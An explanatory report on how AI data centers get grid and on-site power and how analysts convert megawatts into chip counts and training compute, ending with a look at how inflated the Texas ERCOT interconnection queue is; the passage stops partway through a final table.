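# Data-Center Power and Grid Connections as Evidence of AI Scale

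## How does a large AI data center get its electricity?

A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, that houses computer servers and the equipment to power and cool them. AI data centers use graphics processors (GPUs) or similar specialized chips to train AI models and run them for customers. The chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a site also needs power for cooling. The largest sites now draw as much power as a mid-sized city. To connect a load that large, a company must deal with a utility, several public authorities, and often a gas supplier.

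AI developers seldom publish how many chips they run at a given site, but outsiders can often find its grid connection request, the air permit for its generators, or its rows of chillers in satellite photographs. Researchers use these records and images to estimate the site's computing capacity. Most of this evidence comes from the United States, where filings are most public.

### Power and energy

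Power is the rate at which a device uses energy, measured in watts. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts and a gigawatt (GW) is a billion. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a site that draws one gigawatt through all 8,760 hours of a year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh), a terawatt being a thousand gigawatts. Connection requests and permits use megawatts, whereas national statistics use terawatt-hours. Dividing a yearly total in TWh by 8.76 gives the average power in GW. Journalists confuse the units fairly often. The Tom's Hardware headline *403 hyperscale US data centers used staggering 82 Terawatts of electricity* should have read "terawatt-hours", since 82 terawatts would be more than 150 times the average power of the entire US grid.

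A gigawatt is roughly the average electricity demand of Seattle, which uses about 9 million megawatt-hours a year according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the AI industry's chips, data centers and models. The city's peak demand is higher, around 1.7 GW based on a comparison in Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) equates a gigawatt with the demand of around a million US households. That figure is rounded, since a gigawatt would supply about 830,000 households at the 29 kilowatt-hours a day that Ostrovsky gives as the average.

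A data center's power can be given as IT power, which reaches the servers and networking equipment, or as facility power, which also covers cooling and electrical losses. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of facility power capacity to IT power capacity, and for AI sites it is typically between 1.2 and 1.4. Epoch AI puts the average draw of large AI sites at 60–80% of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. A site with 1,000 MW of IT power and a peak PUE of 1.3 therefore has a facility power of 1,300 MW, draws perhaps 780 to 1,040 MW on average, and uses about 7 to 9 TWh a year.

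### From empty land to a live connection

A large AI data center project starts with land near a high-voltage line and, increasingly, a gas pipeline. Stargate Abilene, a Texas campus that serves the AI developer OpenAI, occupies 875 acres. Local officials usually decide on zoning and building permits.

The developer sends a request to the utility that owns the local wires, giving a location, a maximum load in megawatts and a schedule for reaching that maximum. Above a threshold that varies by region, often 50 to 75 MW, the utility treats the customer as a "large load" that needs its own study. Engineers simulate the grid with the new demand under bad conditions, such as the hottest afternoon of the year with one major line out of service. If a line would overload or the voltage would drop too low, they work out which new equipment would prevent it, what it would cost and when it could be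 ready. The utility generally studies the local effects. The grid operator, which runs the transmission system of a whole region (ERCOT in Texas, PJM in the mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest), studies the wider effects and whether the region has enough power plants.

If the developer accepts the cost, construction of the electrical equipment begins. Transmission lines run at voltages far too high for a building, so the site needs a substation, a fenced yard of transformers and switches that steps the voltage down. The utility may also have to reinforce lines many miles away, and a new transmission line usually requires a state commission's approval. Meanwhile, the developer and the utility sign a service contract that sets how many megawatts the utility must be ready to deliver and from what date. The contract commonly includes minimum payments so that other customers don't bear the cost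 of the substation if the data center is never built. The state's utility commission approves the rates and terms of privately owned utilities, while many publicly owned utilities set their own.

Generators need separate permission. Nearly every data center keeps diesel generators for emergencies, and the state environmental agency typically issues their air permit under the federal Clean Air Act. The plans for one data center in Anthropic's Project Rainier include 238 of them. Under Title V of the act, sites that emit more than 100 tons of pollutants a year face major permitting requirements, and Epoch AI calculates that gigawatt-scale diesel generation could reach that limit within hours. Developers who want to generate their own power around the clock therefore use gas.

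The last step is energization, when the utility switches on the supply. Large sites go through this in stages, building by building. When Epoch AI uses imagery to date a site's first operation, it assumes 150 days between a finished roof and working servers, and longer if cooling or power equipment is still missing. At Abilene, a satellite image from September 2025 showed two buildings that Epoch AI judged likely to be fully operational. By April 2026 the site had reached 0.3 GW, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records a rise in the site's estimated IT power from 421 to 618 MW on 28 October as a revision, not as construction progress, so part of the jump probably reflects better information about the site. In November 2025, Epoch AI had forecast that Abilene would pass 1 GW of facility power in July 2026. Even with a peak PUE of 1.4, 618 MW of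 IT power corresponds to only about 865 MW of facility power. Announced capacities and dates for such sites deserve the same caution as this forecast.

### State and federal authority

In the US, states have historically regulated how customers connect to the grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power markets, and had never claimed authority over connecting retail customers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom*. But on 18 June 2026 FERC ordered six regional grid operators to show that their rules for large loads were just and reasonable, or change them. White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules* traces the orders to a directive from the Department of Energy. The orders did not cover ERCOT, the Texas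 grid operator, because the Texas grid is mostly outside FERC's jurisdiction. A project in Abilene, Texas, therefore deals with different authorities from one in Virginia or Ohio.

In October, FERC also rejected most of a plan by the grid operator PJM to curtail large loads that did not bring matching new power plants, partly because the plan intruded on state jurisdiction (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). In its next filing, in November, PJM proposed to study large loads and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). The division of labor could therefore change within a year or two.

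In many other countries, a national transmission company takes the connection request and no equivalent of the state commission exists. Columbia Business School contrasts China, where planners place state-led clusters inland near renewable power to relieve strained grids, with Europe, where fragmented grids and public resistance slow construction. American projects leave the paper trail they do partly because of American institutions.

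### Grid supply and on-site gas

A developer can buy power from the grid or generate it at the data center. On-site power is also called "behind-the-meter" power because the generators are on the customer's side of the utility's meter. IFP, a Washington think tank, considers the choice between grid and on-site power a key decision for any new AI data center, and sees on-site generation as the most viable way to build 5 GW clusters in the US quickly.

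The grid draws on many power plants, so the failure of one seldom affects a customer, but getting connected is slow. Willkie's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026) describes queues with backlogs of several years. A gas plant on the site can start sooner, but its owner needs a pipeline, an air permit and spare turbines in case one breaks down. Chips cost far more than the electricity they use, so a developer will pay extra for power that arrives early.

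The 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the data center xAI (now SpaceXAI) built in Memphis in 2024 needed 155 MW. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. electricity grid stretches thin* describes a 50 MW deal with the Tennessee Valley Authority that took months to come into effect, and a 150 MW substation that was still under construction. The company used gas turbines to make up the shortfall. Ostrovsky cites an analysis by University of Tennessee researchers for *TIME* that found a spike in nitrogen dioxide in nearby neighborhoods after the turbines arrived.

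Most developers want both on-site generation and a grid connection, usually in sequence. Abilene's plan was to start on its own gas plant and add a grid connection as it grew. Utilities now do something similar. According to Latitude Media's *The rise of on-site generation to power AI*, the utility AEP agreed to use up to 1 GW of fuel cells at data centers until the transmission lines are ready. Once the grid connection is in place, the on-site plant can still reduce the data center's demand on the grid during the few hours a year when supply is tight. FERC has required PJM to offer new kinds of service to customers beside a power plant who agree to limit what they take from the grid, according to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation* (2026). SemiAnalysis' *US Grid Constraints Towards 40GW* describes similar combinations of on-site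 and grid power in Texas.

The utility's number can therefore be too low as an estimate of a site's size, and adding the capacity of the grid connection to that of the gas plant can count the same load twice.

### How much power the sites draw now

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives the capacity of the leading sites as of 6 November 2026, and its database adds the fourth and fifth:

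| Site | Owner | Place | IT power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | Amazon | Indiana | 1,037 |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | Memphis, Tennessee | 946 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | Oracle | Texas | 824 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | Georgia | 636 |
| DayOne Nusajaya | DayOne | Johor Bahru, Malaysia | 473 |

The ranking is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that about 80% of its figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For New Carlisle, that gives a range of about 740 to 1,450 MW, which includes the estimates for the next two sites. Another version of Epoch AI's database page, undated but apparently later, puts Colossus 2 first at 1,246 MW. The growth is clearer. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater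 in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028. Together, the 96 sites in Epoch AI's database have 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 GW.

Those figures are capacities. Data centers' actual consumption is harder to establish because no US federal agency collects data on it, and surveys of utility sales group them with other commercial or industrial customers, according to Grist's *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring*. The most detailed estimate so far is in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard-led study published in *Nature Sustainability* in November 2026. It covers hyperscale data centers, the very large ones that serve cloud and internet companies. The team took 675 candidate sites from a commercial database, confirmed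 403 of them with satellite imagery and building footprints, and estimated that these used about 82 TWh between May 2024 and April 2025. That is 1.8% of US electricity, or an average of 9.4 GW.

This number is an estimate, not a metered total. The researchers multiplied each site's capacity by the hours in a year and by an assumed average load of 58%. The 403 sites average 39.9 MW, which makes 16.1 GW in total, and 58% of that over 8,760 hours is 82 TWh. An assumed load of 48% would give 68 TWh, and 70% would give 99 TWh. Can Hankendi, a data center researcher at Boston University who was not involved in the study, called the assumptions reasonable and the results "ballpark numbers", according to Connecticut Public's *Data center climate emissions are worse than previously thought, Harvard study finds* (2026).

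Guidi calls the total a minimum, and Virginia sales figures give some support for that. The study's 142 Virginia sites account for about 15% of the electricity sold in the state, whereas Dominion Energy, the state's largest electricity seller, estimates that data centers bought 28% of what its Virginia subsidiary sold last year. These are shares of different totals, but the gap is wide. Pew Research Center puts electricity use by all US data centers at 183 TWh in 2024, and Gröger, in *Between Energy Transition and US-Rollback*, puts worldwide use at 485 TWh or more in 2025.

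None of these totals is for AI alone. The Harvard team's data did not separate AI from other computing, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Large data centers used nearly 2% of U.S. electricity, Harvard-led study estimates*. New Carlisle's IT power capacity alone is about 26 times the capacity of the study's average site. The study period also ended before any of today's three largest sites had reached a gigawatt.

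### Why electricity is evidence about AI

For a given type of chip, the power needed is roughly proportional to the number of chips. The Memphis figures work out to about 1.5 kilowatts for each H100 and the equipment around it. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so the amount of computing a megawatt supports depends on the chip generation.

A grid connection is also fixed in place. Chips can be moved to another site, but a substation and the lines that feed it serve one location, so a developer who wants the capacity elsewhere has to submit a new connection request. The owner can replace old chips with new ones on the same connection, which changes the site's computing capacity without changing its power.

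Finally, developers normally apply to the utility before they build, so a filing can reveal a planned cluster long before its chips are delivered or even made. Epoch AI found that large US sites take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW of facility power. On-site gas power shortens this notice. xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data center in Memphis online in 122 days.

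## How much computing does a megawatt stand for?

Filings and permits give a site's size in megawatts, but to compare AI developers, an analyst needs to know how much computing those megawatts support. Epoch AI publishes the formulas and default values it uses for this conversion. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the uncertainty comes from the values the analyst must assume, above all the type of chip.

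### The formulas

The first step removes cooling and electrical losses:

IT power = facility power ÷ peak PUE

Without evidence about a particular site, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.4, or 1.2 if the owner is a hyperscaler like Amazon or Google. It expects peak PUE to be slightly higher than the average PUE that companies publish, because cooling uses the most power on hot summer days. Google's average across its data centers was 1.09 in 2025.

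The next step gives the number of AI chips:

Chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The power per chip is its thermal design power, the maker's rating for the heat the cooling system must remove. Server overhead covers the processors, memory and networking that share a server with the AI chips, and IT overhead covers equipment outside the AI servers, such as storage and network switches. For Nvidia chips, Epoch AI calculates the server overhead from data sheets and sets the IT overhead at 1.14. For other makers' chips, it uses a combined factor of 1.74, based on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack that holds 72 GPUs.

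The last step converts chips into H100-equivalents:

H100e = chips × FLOP/s per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a basic calculation on numbers with a decimal point, and FLOP/s is the number a chip can do each second. The divisor is the H100's peak speed with 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's data sheet gives twice that figure because it assumes "sparsity", a technique for skipping calculations that involve zeros, which most training runs don't use. An analyst who forgets to halve the data sheet figure for a newer chip doubles the estimate.

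Nvidia's product names can cause an error of the same size. A GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 GPUs. Epoch AI finds that industry sources reporting 50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips usually mean 50,000 GPUs, so reading the number as superchips doubles the GPU count.

### One gigawatt, worked through

Suppose a hyperscaler's site has 1 GW of facility power. At a peak PUE of 1.2, 833 MW reaches the IT equipment. Each GPU in a GB200 rack draws up to 1.2 kW, or about 2.09 kW with the overhead factor of 1.74, so the site can power about 400,000 of them. Each performs about 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, based on Nvidia's specification of 17.5 × 10¹⁵ for its next chip, Rubin, and SemiAnalysis's estimate that Rubin is roughly 3.5 times as fast as the GB200. Each GPU therefore counts as about 2.5 H100s, and the site has about 1 million H100e. At a peak PUE of 1.4, the IT power falls to 714 MW, which supports about 340,000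 GPUs, or about 860,000 H100e.

The B200 also comes in a lower-power version. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI, lists the B200 at 1 kW and 2.27 times the speed of an H100. With those values, the gigawatt powers about 480,000 chips, or 1.09 million H100e. That is a fifth more chips than with the higher-power version but only 8% more computing capacity, so mistaking a chip's version matters much less than mistaking its generation.

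The overhead is larger for H100s, the older generation. Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kW, or 1.45 kW per chip including IT overhead. The gigawatt can then power about 570,000 H100s. EPRI's rule of thumb that a server's power rating is roughly twice that of its chips gives nearly the same result.

Nvidia's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is in full production. Nvidia says a 100 MW site can run 40,000 Rubin GPUs with a combined 700 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 8-bit training, or about 354,000 H100e. The table treats the 100 MW as IT power, or 2.5 kW per GPU. If Nvidia means facility power, a gigawatt of facility power would support 3.5 million H100e.

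| Chip | IT power per chip | Chips in 1 GW (peak PUE 1.2) | H100e (peak PUE 1.2) | H100e (peak PUE 1.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.45 kW | 570,000 | 570,000 | 490,000 |
| B200 in GB200 racks | 2.09 kW | 400,000 | 1.0 million | 860,000 |
| Rubin | 2.5 kW | 330,000 | 2.9 million | 2.5 million |

Google and Amazon also design their own chips. Google's Ironwood, introduced in 2025, performs 4.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026, *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*). By that measure, each one counts as 2.3 H100s, close to a B200.

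The formulas agree reasonably well with a separate finding by Epoch AI that GPUs account for about 40% of the power in AI data centers. With an overhead of 1.74, the formulas give a GPU share of 41% at a peak PUE of 1.4 and 48% at a peak PUE of 1.2.

### Two checks against known clusters

Owners rarely publish both the power and the chip count of a large site. Meta did in Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, which describes 83,000 GB200 GPUs in a 150 MW data center. The 150 MW is probably IT power, since the site has 60 main switchboards and Meta has historically planned for 2.5 MW of IT power on each. Epoch AI's formula gives about 72,000 GPUs for 150 MW of IT power, 13% too few. Treating the 150 MW as facility power, with a peak PUE of 1.2, would lower the estimate to 60,000, 28% too few.

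Part of the reason is that Meta does not run its chips at full power. A cluster's total output is the number of chips that fit in the power budget multiplied by the performance of each. Lowering the power limit per chip makes room for more chips, and each one loses proportionally less performance than power. The GB200's memory bandwidth, for example, stays constant as the limit falls from 1,200 to 1,000 watts. But it is 15% lower at 800 watts, and the processors and network that every chip needs still draw about as much power as before, so further cuts eventually stop increasing total output. Ardestani and colleagues found that output peaked at about 80% of maximum power, or 960 watts.

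A chip at 960 watts with overhead of 1.74 would need 1.67 kW, so 150 MW would power about 90,000 of them. The real number is lower, possibly because Meta's racks have one conventional processor for every GPU, while Nvidia's reference design has one for every two. Because of the power limit, an outside analyst who uses the formula and data sheet speeds will underestimate the number of chips and overestimate the speed of each. These errors partly cancel.

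The other check is xAI's first Memphis cluster. Its reported 155 MW for 100,000 H100s is only 7% above the 145 MW of IT power that the formula gives. Either the reported figure is close to IT power or the site has much lower cooling overhead than the defaults assume. An analyst who treated 155 MW as facility power and assumed a peak PUE of 1.4 would have estimated only about 76,000 chips. Sources often report megawatts without specifying the kind of power, and that ambiguity can affect an estimate as much as the PUE does.

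### Where the error comes from

The peak PUE adds little uncertainty, since raising it from 1.2 to 1.4 lowers the estimate by 14%. The IT power figure is less certain when it is inferred from cooling equipment than when it comes from a document. Epoch AI gives its estimates an uncertainty factor of 1.4, which would turn 1 million H100e into a range of about 0.7 to 1.4 million.

The chip generation matters far more. A gigawatt of Rubin chips has about five times the computing capacity of a gigawatt of H100s. Epoch AI usually lacks details of the hardware at a site, so it infers the chips from estimates of what each company owned when the site opened, assuming that a chip goes into service one quarter after its sale. It assumes B200s for a Microsoft site that opened by the second quarter of 2025, and a mix of two generations of Google's own chips for a Google site that opened in early 2026.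 The chips are harder to infer for a site that will open in two years, and even the owner may have to guess. Meta's engineers describe planning a data center's power 6 to 12 months before they could get the chips, with limited data from the vendor.

While a site is under construction, the share of it filled with working chips can matter just as much. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio had 92,000 H100e in October 2025 and 680,000 in May 2026, and forecasts 1 million for October 2026. An estimate of the site's computing capacity in October 2025 based on its planned power would have been about ten times too high.

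These errors multiply. An analyst who knows only that a site has 1 GW of facility power could put its computing anywhere from about 250,000 H100e, for a building half full of H100s at a peak PUE of 1.4, to 2.9 million, for a full building of Rubin chips at 1.2. Knowing the chip generation narrows this twelvefold range to a factor of 2.3. If the analyst also knows that the building is full, only the 17% difference between the two PUE values and any error in the power figure remain.

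Planned sites can differ widely in computing per megawatt. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's New Carlisle site will have 1,925 MW of IT power when it is complete in 2028, and Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana will have 1,632 MW. In mid-2026, Epoch AI projected 1.7 million H100e for New Carlisle and 3.7 million for Hyperion, which would give Hyperion about 2.6 times as much computing per megawatt. Hyperion will open later, presumably with newer chips, while Amazon has been filling New Carlisle with its Trainium chips since 2025.

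Such projections also change as information improves. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to have the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s in 2026 and Hyperion to have the equivalent of 5 million when complete. By mid-2026, its figure for Colossus 2 in July was 1.1 million.

### Why a fixed number of megawatts means more computing each year

A government might apply a rule to every data center above 100 MW. At a peak PUE of 1.2, a 100 MW site would have about 57,000 H100e using H100s, 100,000 using B200s and 295,000 using Rubin chips. After two chip generations, a site could therefore have five times as much computing capacity and still not be covered by the rule.

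Estimates of the annual improvement in energy efficiency differ mainly because they cover different hardware. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the performance per watt of leading AI chips doubles about every two years. EPRI reports the same 40%, with a wide confidence interval of 30–60% because the dataset has only nine chips, and a slower 26% for a broader set of 47 GPUs from 2010 to 2023. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that whole clusters improved by 34% a year.

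More recent data support the upper part of this range. Jouppi and colleagues report that the performance per watt of Google's training chips rose by a factor of 29 between 2017 and 2025, or by a factor of about 1.5 a year. A factor of two came from switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, and without it the rate is 1.4. The gains were uneven. Google's 2023 chip was only 6% more efficient than its 2021 chip, and Ironwood was then 5.6 times as efficient as the 2023 chip. The table above implies that Nvidia's performance per watt also rose by a factor of about 1.5 a year between the H100, which entered full production in late 2022, and Rubin.

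Two of Epoch AI's trends for the largest sites give a similar result. The record for computing capacity at a single site doubles every seven months, and the record for power doubles every ten, so computing per megawatt grows by a factor of about 1.4 a year. This evidence is not fully independent, because Epoch AI derives many of its computing estimates from power and chip specifications.

If performance per watt improves 1.4 times a year, a 100 MW threshold would have to fall to about 36 MW after three years and 19 MW after five to cover the same amount of computing. Site owners have a strong reason to adopt more efficient chips. Meta's engineers describe power as scarcer than chips and say the latest generation is often the best way to use a fixed supply of power. They put the GB200 at twice the H100's performance per watt.

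The size of the improvement depends on what the chips are doing. Rubin is about 8.8 times as fast as an H100 with 8-bit numbers but only about 4 times as fast with 16-bit numbers, which many developers have used for training. Memory and the links between chips also affect how fast finished models run, so an H100e figure is best read as a measure of peak arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

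Better algorithms also reduce the computing needed for a given result. EPRI cites an estimate that training efficiency for language models has improved about threefold each year over the past decade. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 405B on benchmarks with about a tenth of the training compute, on a cluster that drew around 3 MW. A threshold based on power would miss a site of that size.

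### From capacity to a training run

The total computing that goes into a model, its training compute, is the speed of the chips multiplied by the length of the run and by utilization, the fraction of peak speed that the run achieves. EPRI gives 30–40% as typical. A run on 1 million H100e for 90 days at 30% would perform

10⁶ × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 7.78 million seconds × 0.3 ≈ 4.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP

That is about 11 times the estimate for xAI's Grok 3 (roughly 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP) and more than 200 times the estimate for GPT-4. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the largest run in EPRI's 2025 study, but later models may well have used more.

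Grok 3 can also serve as a test of the method. It trained on at least 100,000 H100s for perhaps 120 days. With 16-bit numbers, an H100 performs about 0.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so 100,000 of them could have done at most about 10²⁷ FLOP in that time. The published estimate of Grok 3's training compute implies 39% utilization, within EPRI's range. Such estimates usually come from cluster size and duration, so the agreement shows consistency more than accuracy. Measured against the H100's 8-bit speed, utilization was only about 20%. If the gigawatt site also trained with 16-bit numbers at 30% utilization, the 90-day run would come to 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, half the figure above.

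Both results assume that the entire site works on one model, which is seldom true. According to Epoch AI, the industry split its power roughly equally among training, experiments and running finished models in 2025. Several companies can also share a campus. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users of Colossus 2. Developers may also build more capacity than a planned run needs so that they can decide later how to use it. EPRI gives the example of the Amazon campus for Anthropic, which could support a single huge run, but Amazon may use it for smaller models if runs of that scale turn out to be unnecessary.

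Google designs its hardware so that one system can be divided among several jobs. Its Ironwood system connects 9,216 chips, and Jouppi and colleagues explain that this number leaves spares when the system runs four jobs of about 2,000 chips each, a popular size. Google has also trained a single model, Gemini 2.5, on multiple groups of 8,960 chips in more than one data center. In that run, 93% of the running time produced useful progress, compared with 97% for the smaller Gemini 1.0. A site's capacity can therefore overestimate the size of a single run, or underestimate it if the run extends to other sites.

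### How much power will a single run need?

EPRI and Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the largest training runs used 100–150 MW each. They forecast 1–2 GW by 2028 and 4–16 GW by 2030. For comparison, GPT-4 trained on a cluster that drew 22 MW.

Their model divides the growth in training compute by the two trends that reduce the need for power:

Growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in run length × growth in efficiency)

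If each year training compute grows fourfold, runs get 26% longer and hardware gets 40% more efficient, power has to grow by a factor of 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4), or about 2.3, which is close to the observed 2.2. The forecast assumes that training compute grows 4.2 times a year, run length 10–20% and efficiency 33–52%. Its central estimate is that power grows 2.6 times a year, with a range of 2.2 to 2.9.

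The forecast exceeds the historical trend mostly because the researchers expect the length of training runs to grow more slowly. Many recent runs have lasted around 100 days. An earlier analysis that EPRI cites concluded that no run should last more than 14 or 15 months, because a developer who started later with better hardware and algorithms would overtake it. Competition probably sets a much lower limit in practice. If developers cannot extend their runs, they must either build larger clusters or accept slower growth in training compute. Slower growth would make the upper end of the forecast too high, which the researchers acknowledge is possible. They did not model in detail whether utilities and power plants could supply the electricity.

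Pilz and colleagues reached a comparable number by extending the trend in clusters. They projected that the leading system in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. In an older analysis, Epoch AI estimated that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be possible by 2030, with power likely to be the first limit. On Rubin chips at 30% utilization, a 100-day run of that size would take about 13 GW. Longer runs and the more efficient chips of 2029 would lower that figure, so these forecasts are roughly compatible.

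Sites have grown at least as fast as the forecast implies. New Carlisle has about 1.2 GW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2, so a run that used the whole campus would already fall within the range forecast for 2028. Anthropic made a much more aggressive prediction, that frontier runs would need networked clusters totaling 5 GW by 2027.

Runs of several gigawatts might not take place at a single site. EPRI notes that Google has reportedly linked clusters 15 to 50 miles apart, and Epoch AI has described a 10 GW run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. Each of those dozen sites would contribute less than a gigawatt on average, so an estimate from any one grid connection would miss more than 90% of the run. Epoch AI thinks, however, that developers will probably build multi-gigawatt sites first.

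## How much of the demand in interconnection queues is real?

Converting megawatts into chips only makes sense for sites that get built, but interconnection queues, the lists of projects that have asked a utility or grid operator for a connection, also include sites that never will be. In Texas, these probably account for most of the total. Requests from large loads in the ERCOT region, defined there as customers of about 75 MW or more, grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 474 GW in June 2026. The record demand on the Texas grid is a little over 90 GW.

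### What a queue entry contains

Until July 2026, a company could join the Texas queue by filling out an information form, according to Cobler's *Texas grid regulator to consider new rules for data centers* (2026). In late May, projects without a study for ERCOT to review accounted for more than 300 GW of the 438 GW in the queue. For many of these, ERCOT had only the requested megawatts, the timing and a rough location, according to New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW*. Some developers had not confirmed where their site would connect to the grid.

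An entry like this does not show which chips will be installed, which company will use them, or whether the site is for AI. It also did not reserve anything for the applicant. Pablo Vegas, ERCOT's chief executive, told state lawmakers in April 2026 that ERCOT did not hold transmission capacity for projects, according to KETR's *Texas lawmakers held a hearing on data centers* (2026).

A project without a study is not necessarily speculative. Jeff Billo, ERCOT's vice president for interconnection, told its board that some requests were stuck in the utilities' backlogs or still waiting for study work. The Data Center Coalition, an industry association, says some of its members' projects have met every requirement and have been waiting for years.

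### Why one project may file in several places

A developer who wants to build one data center may not know which of five possible sites can get power first, and the utility can answer only after a slow study. If filing is nearly free, it makes sense to apply at all five sites and drop four later. A developer who wants 1 GW then adds 5 GW to the queue. BIC Magazine's *Texas grid sees 233 GW in data center requests* describes technology companies hedging in this way.

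Speculators also inflate the queues. Ryan McEntush of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, writes that many Texas requests are for projects with no customer yet, often from developers who have never run a GPU. Several developers may also apply to connect sites that they hope to rent to the same AI company. Only one can win that tenant's business, even though none has filed a duplicate request.

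Long queues also encourage more filing, because developers gain more from applying early and in several places when the wait is longer. Each new request changes the expected load on nearby power lines, so engineers have to redo finished studies. Joshua Rhodes, a research scientist at the University of Texas, calls this a "never-ending re-study loop" in KERA News' *As data centers flock to Texas* (2026).

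These effects multiply. Data centers account for about 90% of the 474 GW, or 427 GW. Suppose that each real plan appears in the queue three times, that half of the plans find a customer and financing, and that the finished sites use 80% of the power they asked for. The 427 GW would then become

427 × 1/3 × 1/2 × 0.8 ≈ 57 GW

These values are only illustrative, but none of them is extreme, and together they remove almost 90% of the total.

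### How the Texas queue reached 474 GW

ERCOT wrote its old rules for 40 to 50 large loads at a time. It received 225 new requests in 2025 and nearly 200 more in the first quarter of 2026. When the queue had just passed 200 GW, 80 of its projects had each requested more than 1 GW (Henry, 2026, *Large Load Update*). Epoch AI's November 2026 ranking of the world's largest AI sites included only one above 1 GW of IT power.

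The growth was also uneven. The queue stood at 233 GW around the turn of the year and shrank slightly in February and early March, when some developers cancelled, according to ERCOT's *March TAC Report* (2026). By the beginning of April it had passed 410 GW. RTO Insider's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Queue Hits 410 GW* (2026) attributes the jump to the many requests submitted by a single utility, Oncor. A sudden rise may therefore partly reflect when a utility forwards its customers' requests to ERCOT, rather than a sudden change in developers' plans.

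The 474 GW figure comes from *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), a presentation to state senators. Texas officials do not treat it as a forecast. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the Public Utility Commission of Texas, said on a podcast in June 2026 that "a lot of that load will not actually come here" (quoted in Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, OilPrice.com).

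Vegas had been similarly cautious in April, when ERCOT filed a preliminary forecast that demand would peak at 368 GW in 2032, including more than 250 GW from large loads. ERCOT based the forecast partly on utilities' data about their large customers, and state law required ERCOT to file it. That same week, Vegas said he believed the forecast was higher than the growth that should be expected, according to KRGV's *Texas grid operator forecasts massive growth in demand*. Gleeson wanted the agencies to refine the forecast to make it more usable.

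### Are there enough chips?

Chip supply provides a check that doesn't depend on opinions of the developers. At a peak PUE of 1.2, the 427 GW of data center requests could power about 170 million B200 GPUs or 140 million Rubin GPUs. A July 2026 paper estimated that 20.2 million AI chips had been produced so far.

Not every data center is for AI, but even if only a third of the power requested in Texas were for AI, those data centers would need more than twice as many chips as the industry had ever made. The Texas requests also total more than 20 times the combined facility power of the 96 sites in Epoch AI's database.

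The requests are for future years, however, and chip production is growing fast. At 1.45 to 2.09 kW of IT power per chip and a peak PUE of 1.2, 20.2 million chips would need roughly 35 to 50 GW. The world's 8-bit computing capacity recently grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year, while computing per watt improves by a factor of about 1.4 a year, so the power that AI chips need is growing by a factor of nearly 1.9 a year. At that rate, the world's AI chips would need 427 GW by around 2030, so using all the power requested in Texas by then would take every AI chip in the world. If Texas had a tenth of the chips, they would need about 43 GW.

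That estimate assumes several more years of very fast growth, so it is closer to an optimistic case than a central one. It also ignores the supply of electricity. Developers have asked ERCOT to connect 463 GW of new generation and storage, but only 78 GW of it is gas. Nearly all the rest is solar, wind and batteries, and many of those projects may be speculative too.

### Sorting requests by strength of evidence

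A request becomes better evidence as the developer spends money on it and as other companies commit to it. The table shows how much of the Texas queue had reached each stage in June and July 2026.

| Stage | What the developer has done | Texas total |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asked for a connection, without a study that ERCOT accepts | 274 GW |
| Study | Completed an accepted study but not sent ERCOT a dynamic model | 20 GW |
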